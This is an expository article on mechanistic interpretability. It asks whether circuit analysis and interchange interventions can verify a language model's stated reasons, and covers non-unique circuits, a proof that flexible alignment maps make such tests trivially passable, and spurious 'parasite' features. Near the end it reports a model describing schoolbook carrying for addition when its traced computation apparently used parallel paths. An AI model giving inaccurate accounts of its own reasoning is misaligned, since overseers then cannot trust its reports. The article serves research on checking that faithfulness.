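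In the example, the choice between Alice and Bob depends on which alignment maps are allowed. Researchers can give reasons for allowing some maps and not others, and once they have settled that, the answer no longer depends on anyone's taste. This is a narrower claim than the conclusion of *Paper Spotlight*, which is that whether a true mechanism exists is subjective and depends on which features a person finds useful.

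### Variation between networks

All these counts concern a single network with fixed weights, but networks that behave identically can also have different circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and then tested every set of hidden units. All 30 networks were 100% accurate, but the circuit had two units in ten of them, three in nineteen and four in one.

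A stated reason is about the network that gave it, and that network might have a unique explanation even if other networks work differently. But because networks vary in this way, researchers who have checked a reason in one model can't assume that the check holds for a retrained copy, even if the copy is equally accurate.

### Are the tests too easy?

So many explanations may be accepted because the tests are so easy to pass. XOR has only four input combinations, so a circuit that gave random outputs would have a 1 in 16 chance of zero error. A task with thousands of inputs would rule out far more explanations.

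The forum posts tested circuits on additional inputs. *How far can observation take us* added random noise to the inputs and also used values far outside the usual range, such as 10 in place of 1. Neither test clearly separated the two best circuits. In another network, trained without noise, one circuit did better on noisy inputs and a different one did better on the unusual values.

The circuit-first search has another weakness because it judges each circuit by running it alone, which can't show whether the full network also relies on other parts. *Poking and editing the circuits* tests this on the two circuits that had tied. When the experimenters changed neurons that the full network and the circuit shared, one circuit predicted the effects slightly better than the other. But when they pushed neurons outside the circuits to extreme values, the network's behaviour changed, although every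 circuit implied that it wouldn't.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* ran the full network on two different inputs and transplanted activations from one run into the other. Transplanting the activations of each candidate circuit didn't single out one candidate, because several had perfect scores. Transplanting everything outside the circuit instead gave one set of neurons the highest score, but the different ways of connecting those neurons all had the same scores.

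These posts study very small networks, and the final ranking comes from only one network. Still, their results make it likely that some of the 85 zero-error circuits would fail a stricter test and that more than one would pass. The objection doesn't apply to the 159 alignment maps, because an interchange intervention leaves the full network running.

Describing neurons only as on or off also increases the number of valid interpretations. Some of the 535.8 interpretations per circuit probably differ only in where they put a neuron's cut-off, like the NAND and NOR readings of a single neuron described earlier. A richer vocabulary would remove these choices, but it would also allow explanations the search didn't consider, such as counting, so the total could rise or fall.

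### When do equivalent circuits arise?

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, examines which conditions produce several equivalent circuits. The researchers also trained small multilayer perceptrons on Boolean tasks, varying the architecture and the training. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, in line with the earlier result. Training methods that encourage sparsity, so that fewer connections carry the computation, correlated only weakly with uniqueness.

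Task complexity was a strong predictor. As tasks became simpler, the networks collapsed to a single causal pathway, with a growing number of redundant circuits around it. This fits Méloux and colleagues' finding that the count fell when their networks had to learn several gates. A large number of circuits may therefore be harmless when checking a stated reason. If the circuits all contain the same pathway and differ only in what they add to it, they may well support the same conclusion about what the network checked.

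The two trends make it hard to extrapolate from small networks. Language models are far wider than these perceptrons, which should increase the number of explanations, but they also learn far harder tasks, which should reduce it. Experiments with logic gates can't show which effect is stronger, though *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of non-identifiability in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

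## Proofs that causal alignment can be too permissive

Alice and Bob read different algorithms into the same three neurons, and whether both readings passed depended on which alignment maps were allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves the task.

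### What the theorem assumes

Geiger and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a network's internals, but their theory lets researchers redescribe a layer before they look for variables in it. The alignment map, written φ, translates the layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. It never gives two activation patterns the same coordinates, so one can always translate back. An interchange intervention now copies the variable's coordinates, instead of whole neurons, from the source activations, *h_s*, to the base activations, *h_b*:

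$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_b),\, \phi(h_s))\big)$$

The rest of the network then runs on *h′*. Distributed alignment search normally uses rotations for φ, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. The theorem allows any one-to-one map and assumes the following:

- One can list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
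- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation pattern that would make it the clear winner.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task on every input.

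Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely represent different inputs differently when their weights are random and have unlimited precision. They concede that models with large vocabularies may be unable to produce some outputs, but cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

"Any algorithm" means any algorithm that gives the same outputs as the network, so the theorem does not show that a network that computes XOR can be aligned with an algorithm for AND.

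### Why a perfect map always exists

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. In an XOR example, a layer has two neurons and the algorithm has one variable there. One coordinate stands for the variable and the other is spare.

The map first gives every input its own number in each coordinate. The inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 become (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). Either coordinate alone identifies the input, so a lookup table can convert it into the value of any variable. For the variable "A alone is on", 3 means true and the other numbers mean false.

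An interchange intervention mixes these pairs. If the source is 11 and the base is 01, the swap gives (4, 2). No input produces this pair, so the map doesn't yet match it to any activations, and the proof can choose them freely. It chooses unused activations that make the rest of the network give the same output as the algorithm after the swap. These never run out, because each output is produced by a continuous region of activations, while the possible swaps are countable.

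The two XOR algorithms predict different outputs for this swap:

| Algorithm | Variable taken from source 11 | Rest of the algorithm on base 01 | Predicted output | Activations chosen for (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-alone | "A alone is on" is false | "B alone is on" is true | 1 | Any unused pattern that leads to 1 |
| Both-on | "Both are on" is true | "At least one is on" is true | 0 | Any unused pattern that leads to 0 |

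Each algorithm passes because its own map contains its predictions. The proof repeats the procedure in every later layer that contains a variable, ensuring that the spare coordinates carry forward everything the algorithm still needs. It requires only that the network keep different inputs distinguishable and be able to produce any output given the right activations.

### A test that every reason passes

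Suppose a researcher turns a model's stated reason into an algorithm with the right outputs, fits an unrestricted map and finds an IIA of 1. This is no evidence for the reason, because a perfect map would have existed even if the reason were false. Starting the search from the stated reason then biases the result as much as possible, because the search can't fail in principle.

The identified set now contains every algorithm that reproduces the network's outputs, so the test confirms a stated reason only if it already follows from those outputs. For XOR, the test still confirms "I used both inputs" but leaves "I checked whether both were on" undecided for every network that meets the assumptions, whatever its weights.

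Behavioural tests can still refute some stated reasons, such as a claim that the expert's sentence made no difference, but these tests don't require looking inside the network.

### Finding such maps in practice

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity and scored them on held-out data. The simplest maps used whole neurons, the next were linear (rotations and reflections), and the most complex were reversible neural networks, which can represent non-linear maps.

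The first experiment used a version of the shapes puzzle in which lists of numbers replace the shapes. The networks had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and solved the task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the IIA of the algorithm that compares both pairs fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the comparisons are easier to find earlier in the network. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. On networks with random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%, while guessing would give about 50%.

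A larger experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models. The models had to name the recipient in sentences where one of two people gives something to the other. The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps also aligned the algorithm with the smaller ones. IIA reached 100% on untrained models of every size.

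The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they don't solve the task. Their perfect scores are in some ways more worrying than the proof. An untrained model can't identify who received the mango, so that ability must have come from training the map. The perfect scores are possible only because the test swaps activations between different inputs. If the base and source inputs were identical, the model's wrong answers would lower its score.

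Training did not always find the maps that exist according to the theorem. One algorithm for the number puzzle copies the first item and does the rest in a single step, and its IIA stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. With 1.28 million training examples, a reversible network couldn't get above 55% even on the examples it was trained on. With only 1,000 examples, it exceeded 99% on them, probably by memorising them. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible networks were too small to represent the map.

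Another task compares two algorithms. The input has three pairs, and the output is true if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. One algorithm, "And-Or", checks exactly that. The other, "And-Or-And", checks whether the first two pairs both match, then whether the last two both match, and accepts either. With linear maps, And-Or had the higher IIA, while And-Or-And's fell towards 0.5 in the later layers. With large non-linear maps, both had almost perfect IIA everywhere. A model that gave either algorithm as its reason would therefore pass the non-linear test.

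The linear result doesn't settle which procedure the network uses, either. In a follow-up with smaller non-linear maps, And-Or was the one that fell short in some layers, and Sutter and colleagues speculate that it may not truly describe the network.

### Is there a good reason to require linear maps?

The obvious response is to restrict the maps. The proof only works if the map can send each swapped pair anywhere, which a linear map can't do.

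*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example that shows what a restriction can achieve. A circuit for the shapes puzzle records whether the first pair is alike, as True or False, and then computes the final answer in one step. It never records whether the second pair is alike, but this follows from the two values it does have. The second pair is alike exactly when those values are both True or both False.

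A map that performs this calculation aligns the circuit perfectly with the algorithm that compares both pairs. When the experimenter changes "first pair alike" under this map, translating the change back to the circuit also rewrites the final answer. Many people would deny that the circuit compares the pairs separately, and Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge this intuition. No linear map can do the calculation, so allowing only linear maps excludes this alignment.

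*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under intervention doesn't show where each variable is represented, and also requires each concept to correspond to its own block of coordinates. That requirement alone doesn't rule out the maps in the theorem, because they already give every variable a separate coordinate.

Allowing only whole neurons would be too strict. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to spread information over many neurons, so this rule would reject many good explanations. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that an earlier search for the shapes algorithm in a trained network failed with sets of neurons but succeeded after a rotation.

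The case for linear maps is that networks may store variables as directions, an idea known as the *linear representation hypothesis*. Researchers have used linear methods to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and syntax, among other things. Linear encoding is also plausible because later parts of a network can easily use information that is linearly readable. The studies show that linear encodings are common, but because the researchers assumed linearity when they chose their methods, they would have missed most non-linear encodings.

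Some small networks use non-linear encodings. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite recurrent networks that store a symbol as a vector's direction and the symbol's position as the vector's length, but they knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues are more sceptical of the linear representation hypothesis, noting that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the work that found this circle as evidence of linear features with more than one dimension, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as linear.

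The Pythia experiment gives some independent support. During training, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the most complex maps scored nearly perfectly throughout. Intuitively, a method that finds an algorithm only once the model can do the task is more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this intuition into an argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

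A linear restriction is therefore a reasonable working assumption, but if a network encodes the true variable non-linearly, a linear search will miss it and may find only a variable from a competing explanation. We could then reject a faithful stated reason or accept an unfaithful one.

### Dormant pathways and parasite features

Linear maps can also produce false positives. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues started the dispute about dormant pathways mentioned earlier. A network with three neurons shows the problem. The input *x* is −1 or 1. The first neuron copies *x* but has no outgoing connections, the second is always 0, and the third also copies *x*. The output is the third neuron plus twice the second, so it equals *x*, and only the third neuron contributes to it.

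Now suppose an experimenter looks for *x* along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, *u* = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The base input is −1, with activations (−1, 0, −1), and the source input is 1, with activations (1, 0, 1). Replacing the base's value along *u* with the source's gives

$$h' = h_b + (u\cdot h_s - u\cdot h_b)\,u = (-1,0,-1) + (1,1,0) = (0,1,-1)$$

The output is now −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, as if the experimenter had changed *x*. The opposite swap changes the output from 1 to −1, so IIA is perfect. The intervention worked by switching on the second neuron, which is otherwise always 0, and left the third neuron, which normally determines the output, unchanged.

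According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on one's definition of causality. The example is fairly harmless for a stated reason such as "I used *x*", because only the location is wrong.

The problem is worse when a map joins two different concepts. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map can use a direction at 45 degrees to both, so that swapping the subject's gender also moves the activations along the direction that controls the verb.

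For example, suppose singular subjects have a value of −0.5 along the verb direction and the model writes a plural verb above 0. Swapping the value for "the woman" into a sentence about "the man" adds 1 to both the gender neuron and the verb direction. The verb direction rises to 0.5, so the model writes "are" instead of "is". Gender seems to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron.

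In this case the model's ordinary behaviour reveals the mistake, because the model also writes "is" after "the woman". A false algorithm that gave the right ordinary outputs would be harder to catch. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search found spurious links of this kind in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These cases show that a high IIA under a linear map can support a false reason, but they don't prove that linear maps can fit any algorithm to any network.

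### Rocks, computation and new inputs

Philosophers raised a similar problem long before researchers studied alignment maps. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 attacked the idea that a physical system implements a computation whenever its successive states can be matched to the computation's states. A rock passes through different physical states as it warms up. If a program goes through states P, Q and P, we can label the rock's first state P, its second Q and its third P, and by that standard the rock has run the program.

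David Chalmers replied that matching a computation's sequence of states isn't enough to implement it. The computation's state must also divide into components that correspond to parts of the system, and the causal relations between these parts must match. The labels on the rock don't meet this standard because they don't establish what would have happened if the rock had been in a different state.

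Interchange interventions test this kind of "what if", and the theorem's maps pass them all. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than those of Putnam and Searle. Unlike those arguments, though, it applies only to systems that solve the task, which a rock doesn't. Requiring the parts to be physical ones, such as neurons, would bring back the rule that was too strict for trained networks.

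Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion that the network implements every such algorithm, because each map would in principle give an experimenter full control over the output. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation, since a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new circumstances. If a child solves the shapes puzzle by comparing each pair, the same method should work when arrows replace the shapes, provided the child can tell up from down. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

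They also concede that it would be hard to demand more than a perfect alignment from an explanation of a single, precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time. Most stated reasons go beyond this case, because they have implications for other inputs as well as for the answer the model has already given. A model that chose X because of the chemistry in the question should choose differently if the chemistry changes, and researchers can test this.

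Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation matters. They describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, because building it requires complete information about the network and its activations. When they tested the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on names absent from the map's training data, even complex maps could no longer align the untrained model with the algorithm. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps scored fairly high.

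Using new names thus distinguished a model that can do the task from one that cannot. Checking a stated reason also requires distinguishing rival algorithms within a model that can do the task, which is harder. In the task with three pairs, testing on new inputs of the same kind (newly drawn random numbers) was not enough to choose between And-Or and And-Or-And, because both scored almost perfectly with non-linear maps.

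## Multiple circuits in pretrained language models

Pretrained language models have too many possible circuits to list. GPT-2, an early, small model, has about 32,500 connections between its components, which gives 2³²⁵⁰⁰ possible circuits. Researchers instead run a search several times under different conditions and compare the results. If the searches find different circuits that work equally well, the circuit is not unique. As in the logic-gate networks, though, the circuits may differ only in their location in the network, which rarely matters when checking a model's stated reason.

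### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for competing circuits in GPT-2. The model's main components are attention heads, which move information between words, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the activations at each word separately. An *edge* carries one component's output to a later component. In the main task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A circuit answers correctly if it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

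The search gives every edge an adjustable score and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$F + aS + bC + cO$$

Here *F* penalises wrong answers and *S* penalises large circuits. *C* penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can do the task without it. *O* penalises edges that an earlier circuit used. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* are the weights on *S*, *C* and *O*.

This produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that chose the right name every time. GPT-2 also makes no mistakes on these sentences, so both circuits have zero circuit error on the choice between the two names. They share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was more than 91% accurate.

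Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times on the name task. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, which had 929 edges on average. The overlap penalty explains little of this, because 20 searches that omitted it and differed only in their random starting points found circuits with only 20 edges in common.

Some of the variety arises because the task places few constraints on a circuit. With another search method, the lowest overlap between circuits rose from 6.4% when a circuit only had to choose the right name to 34.0% when it had to reproduce GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word.

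The circuits also share far more components than edges, so they often connect the same parts in different ways. Chen and colleagues compare the edges and accuracy of the circuits but do not test whether the circuits run the same algorithm.

### A circuit with three edges

Even if most edges vary, every circuit might need the same small core. Starting from the 11 common edges, Chen and colleagues found a three-edge circuit that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to a late attention head, and then to the output.

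Removing any one of these three edges from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single edge is indispensable. When they banned all three from the search, however, they no longer found a circuit with accuracy above 80% on the whole task. They found good circuits only after splitting the sentences by the order of the names. A circuit that handles only one order might succeed by always choosing the name that comes first, so these circuits don't show that the general task can be done without the three edges.

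The wiring of the small, three-edge circuit suggests its algorithm. Some of an attention head's inputs determine which words it attends to, and others determine what information it takes from them. The circuit supplies only the second kind, so the head cannot single out a name and presumably gives every word the same weight. Its output would then depend on little more than how often each name occurs, so it probably favours the less frequent name.

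In the best-known account of this task, by contrast, GPT-2 has *name-mover heads* that attend to the right name and copy it. A stated reason such as "I picked out Mary's name and copied it" would fit this account but not the other. That difference is only an inference from the wiring. The small circuit is also wrong on 13.3% of the sentences, so a strict limit on circuit error would exclude it.

### An argument from counting

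Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that such circuits should exist. They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores on each test sentence, so that a circuit's effect is approximately the sum of its edges' effects. Suppose there are *D* scores in total and we round each to the nearest multiple of a small number δ. Two different circuits with *s* edges must then have the same rounded scores if

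$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

Here *E* is the number of edges in the model and *B* is the most that any edge can add to a score. The left side counts the possible circuits and the right side is an upper limit on the number of different rounded results. If there are more circuits than results, at least two circuits must have the same result. A stricter version of the inequality guarantees that some pair of circuits with the same result has few edges in common. If the model's answer scores far enough above the alternatives, the small differences in score between these circuits don't change the answer.

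The guarantee holds only for small tests, because *D* grows with every sentence added. The proof uses a simplified network in which a model of GPT-2's size has 12 × 13 = 156 removable edges, so it has at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. The right side is at least 2ᴰ, so the inequality fails once there are 78 sentences with two scores each. The argument also shows only that the two circuits agree with each other, and it assumes that both stay close to the full model. Low-overlap circuits may still exist when the inequality fails, but in that case the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

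### Copying common and rare words

Two circuits with different edges may implement the same mechanism, and researchers could easily mistake them for two mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this possibility in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models saw a series of unrelated words, then the start of the series again, and had to predict the next word. For example, the right answer after "A B C D … A B C" is D.

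The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in Pythia's training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran the search three times per condition, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits across the five models. The search removes an edge if replacing its signal with the signal from a scrambled input hardly changes the output.

Two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands (38.5% against 36.6% in the largest model), and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words had more edges. At first sight, this suggests that the models might use specialised circuits to copy rare words.

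A *transfer test* checks this by running a circuit on inputs from another condition. The researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. If the added edges were specialised, they should mainly help with words from their own band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band.

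The circuits also share a core of edges that appear in most conditions. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all models above 70 million parameters. But in the largest model, the edges found in all five conditions recovered only 13.7%.

A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained on the edges' own band. It disappeared when the researchers set the removed signals to zero instead of replacing them with signals from scrambled inputs. But zeroing also left the larger models' circuits almost unable to do the task, so there was little room for a difference to show.

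Much of the variation in circuit structure comes from noise in the search. When the researchers repeated the search within one band of the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet across the five models, circuits performed almost equally well on the words used to find them and on words from another search in the same band.

They repeated the main tests on a grammatical task in which the model chooses between "is" and "are" after a distracting noun. The circuits again differed in structure but transferred well, and only one of the five models showed a statistically significant advantage for a circuit's own band.

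### What a transfer test can detect

High transfer is informative only if the test would have detected separate mechanisms. To check this, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token determined whether to copy a word from the prompt, as before, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

Six models learned both rules and used separate parts for each. Disabling the attention heads in their upper three layers impaired copying but not the memorised rule, while disabling the MLPs in those layers impaired the memorised rule but not copying. The transfer test detected the two mechanisms in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 78.9% on average, compared with 21.1% for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

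But these two rules give different answers, while rival algorithms for the same task may give the same ones. The both-on and one-alone algorithms for XOR agree on every input, so a circuit that runs either would pass every transfer test. High transfer therefore shows that two circuits do the same job, but they may do it by different steps.

The researchers also used interchange interventions, in which they took the activations at the last word of one prompt and pasted them into the run on another prompt, whose words came from a different band. In the four larger models, the output changed to the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and swaps within one band did no better. However, these scores come from the layers where the swap worked best. In one model this was layer 23 of 24, by which point the answer is usually already determined. The result therefore provides little evidence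 about the steps that led to the answer.

Language models often copy sequences using two kinds of attention head. Some heads register which word came before the current one, and *induction heads* use this to find the earlier occurrence of the sequence and copy the word that followed. Both kinds are concentrated among the edges found in all five conditions, at least in the larger models. This is the best evidence that the circuits run the same algorithm. They probably do, although the study did not test for specialisation inside a component or at particular word positions.

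### Scoring components instead of edges

Many studies score circuits in a way that hides such differences. If a component has even one edge in the circuit, they keep all its outgoing edges during the test. In the largest Pythia model, the edges found in all five conditions give an accuracy of about 12% on their own, and keeping every outgoing edge of the same components adds 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, doing so adds 22 points.

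This could mislead someone checking a stated reason. In the expert case, suppose a proposed circuit leaves out the edge that carries the expert's verdict towards the answer. If the component that sends the verdict has another edge in the circuit, the coarse test restores the missing edge. The circuit may then score well because of the expert's influence, even though it appears to show that the expert had none.

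### Separate groups of neurons that change an answer

Researchers also make claims about groups of neurons. When the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studies how many neurons such a change requires in smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons.

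Answering each question takes two steps. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify the character, Simba, and then his father's killer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from a question about the first step only, such as who the main character is. In most cases, the model then scored the intermediate answer (here, Simba) above the correct one (Scar). Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

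A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, so Yavuz could test them all. The full group was rarely necessary. Four neurons were enough for the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, and for some questions a single neuron was enough. Often, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer:

| Model | Questions tested | Answer changed by all 12 neurons | Answer also changed by each of two separate subsets |
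|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the *margin*, the score of the correct answer minus that of the intermediate one. The full group changed the answer in 28 cases. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, and in 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. This result is exploratory, because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the results for one of the models.

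The pattern arises because the neurons' effects roughly add up. A sum of their individual effects accounts for most of the variation between subsets. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3, any four neurons will reverse the answer, and the group can be split into three separate sets of four. If the margin is 7, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, so separate subsets are not evidence of rival algorithms.

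Changing an answer by overwriting neurons does not show that those neurons originally produced it. Overwriting the same neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question also cut the margin by about 85–92%, so part of the effect is disruption unrelated to Simba. The experiment therefore only weakly supports a stated reason such as "I first worked out that the main character is Simba".

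### Neurons that matter for every question

In another experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin between the options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect of zeroing the selected neurons together was almost exactly the sum of their individual effects, and zeroing them reduced the margin nearly as much on new questions. These results could be read as evidence that the neurons store knowledge about capitals.

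Then Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and the margin hardly changed. The activations were almost the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation from their average of only 0.12. Zeroing had removed a nearly constant signal that the model needs whichever country the question is about. So if the model said "I recalled that Paris is the capital of France", the zeroing result would not show that these neurons carried that information.

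The same problem may affect searches for circuits. Chen and colleagues set removed edges to zero in most of their experiments, so their circuits may need some edges only to supply constant signals. They also compared zeroing with replacement for one search method. With replacement, the method kept 353 edges on average, and 29% of all the edges it found appeared in every run, compared with 2,195 edges and 4% with zeroing. Some of the disagreement between circuits therefore seems to come from how the search removes edges.

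### Features are not unique either

Many researchers describe activations in terms of *features* instead of neurons. To find these features, they train a *sparse autoencoder*, which learns a large set of directions and describes each activation pattern as a sum of a few of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Leask and colleagues (2025) for the finding that these features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity.

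Whether a model represents one thing or two can depend on the features chosen to describe its activations. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 3. With the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), this pattern is the sum of two active features, each with a strength of 3. With the features (1, 1) and (1, −1), it is a single active feature with a strength of 3. Both descriptions are exact. Describing the pattern (3, 0) takes one feature from the first pair but two from the second.

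Some claims do not depend on this choice, because both pairs of features describe the same plane of activations. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders can find different features but similar subspaces. A claim that the expert's verdict is represented somewhere in a subspace may therefore hold up better than a claim that a particular feature represents it.

### One algorithm or several

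Suppose a Pythia model could explain its copying, and its explanation was "I found where this sequence occurred earlier and repeated the next word." If all the circuits run the induction algorithm, this explanation is true whichever circuit researchers choose. But if an algorithm that never looks for the earlier occurrence fitted the model equally well, researchers couldn't tell whether the explanation was true, even if they could locate each algorithm precisely.

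None of these studies tested two rival algorithms with the same outputs on one pretrained model. Sutter and colleagues compared two such algorithms in networks trained for the purpose, but tested only one on Pythia. The three-edge circuit in GPT-2 is at most a hint that a rival algorithm exists. The pretrained models in which these studies compared circuits or groups of neurons have at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the tasks are simple, such as copying a word or recalling a fact.

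*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites some evidence that pretrained models use more than one mechanism. Ortu and colleagues found that recalling a fact and following a contradictory statement in the prompt involve competing mechanisms. Mahaut and Franzon found that models can produce similar-looking repetition through different internal computations. Franco and colleagues found that different sentence templates for the name task lead to different circuits.

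A researcher who averages over many prompts could therefore attribute the wrong mechanism to a particular answer. Examining that answer on its own may show which mechanism was active, which makes this problem easier to solve than one where two algorithms fit the model equally well on the same answer. In that case, examining the answer further with the same test won't show which algorithm the model used.

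## Scoring stated reasons against a model's internals

Several research groups already use evidence from a model's internals to score its stated reasons. Each score needs a *standard*, which is the account of what happened inside the model that the researchers treat as correct. If a rival account fits the same evidence, a reason that fails against one standard might pass against the other.

### Did Claude carry the 1?

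Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report the best-known mismatch of this kind in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, how it had added two numbers, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The computation they traced instead ran along parallel paths, with one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit.

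Suppose the estimate for 36 + 59 is 92. The digits 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, and the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the answer is 95. This works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, and no step needs to record whether the ones add up to more than 9.

Both methods give the right answer to every sum, so correct outputs can't distinguish them. Some mistakes would also look the same, since a forgotten carry and an estimate of 87 would both give 85.

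The stated reason contains several claims, and the two methods disagree about only some of them:

| Part of the stated reason | Schoolbook method | Parallel paths |
|---|---|---|
| "I got the last digit from 6 and 9" | true | true |
| "I carried the 1" | true | false |
| "I added 3, 5 and the carried 1" | true | false |

The verdict on the first part would be the same under either account. The verdict on the other two parts depends on the network computing no carry anywhere, and tracing is poorly suited to showing that something is absent.

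To trace a computation, Lindsey and colleagues first train a *transcoder*, which replaces the neurons in the model's MLPs with 30 million features. Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLPs exactly, so on each prompt they add back the difference between its activations and the real ones as *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret. They copy the attention patterns from the original model. Then they calculate how strongly each feature contributes to later features and to the output, remove the weak contributions, and group features with related meanings by hand.

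A carry could be hidden in the error nodes or among the contributions removed from the graph. It could also depend on the attention patterns, which the graph takes as given without explaining why a head attends to one digit and not another. If another valid circuit contained a path by which the ones affect the tens, we couldn't tell whether "I carried the 1" was true.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They treat the graphs as hypotheses about the original model, and say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They test the hypotheses by changing features in the original model. But their technique holds activations at the changed values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects up to that layer necessarily match the graph. After that layer, the graph may predict indirect effects that don't exist in the model. They therefore give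 most weight to changes in the model's output.

An interchange intervention could test whether the model carries. Suppose the experimenter makes the last-digit path behave as if the second number ended in 0, and leaves the estimate at 92. The last digit is now 6. If the model carries, the carry disappears and the output is 86. If the paths are separate, the output is 96, the number ending in 6 that is nearest to 92.

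The stated reason could still be false even if the model used a different circuit. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) proposes another account, in which three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by manipulating the helix. The paper covers different models, so it isn't evidence about Claude. But if Claude added this way, "I carried the 1" would presumably still be false, because the helix method doesn't need a carry either.

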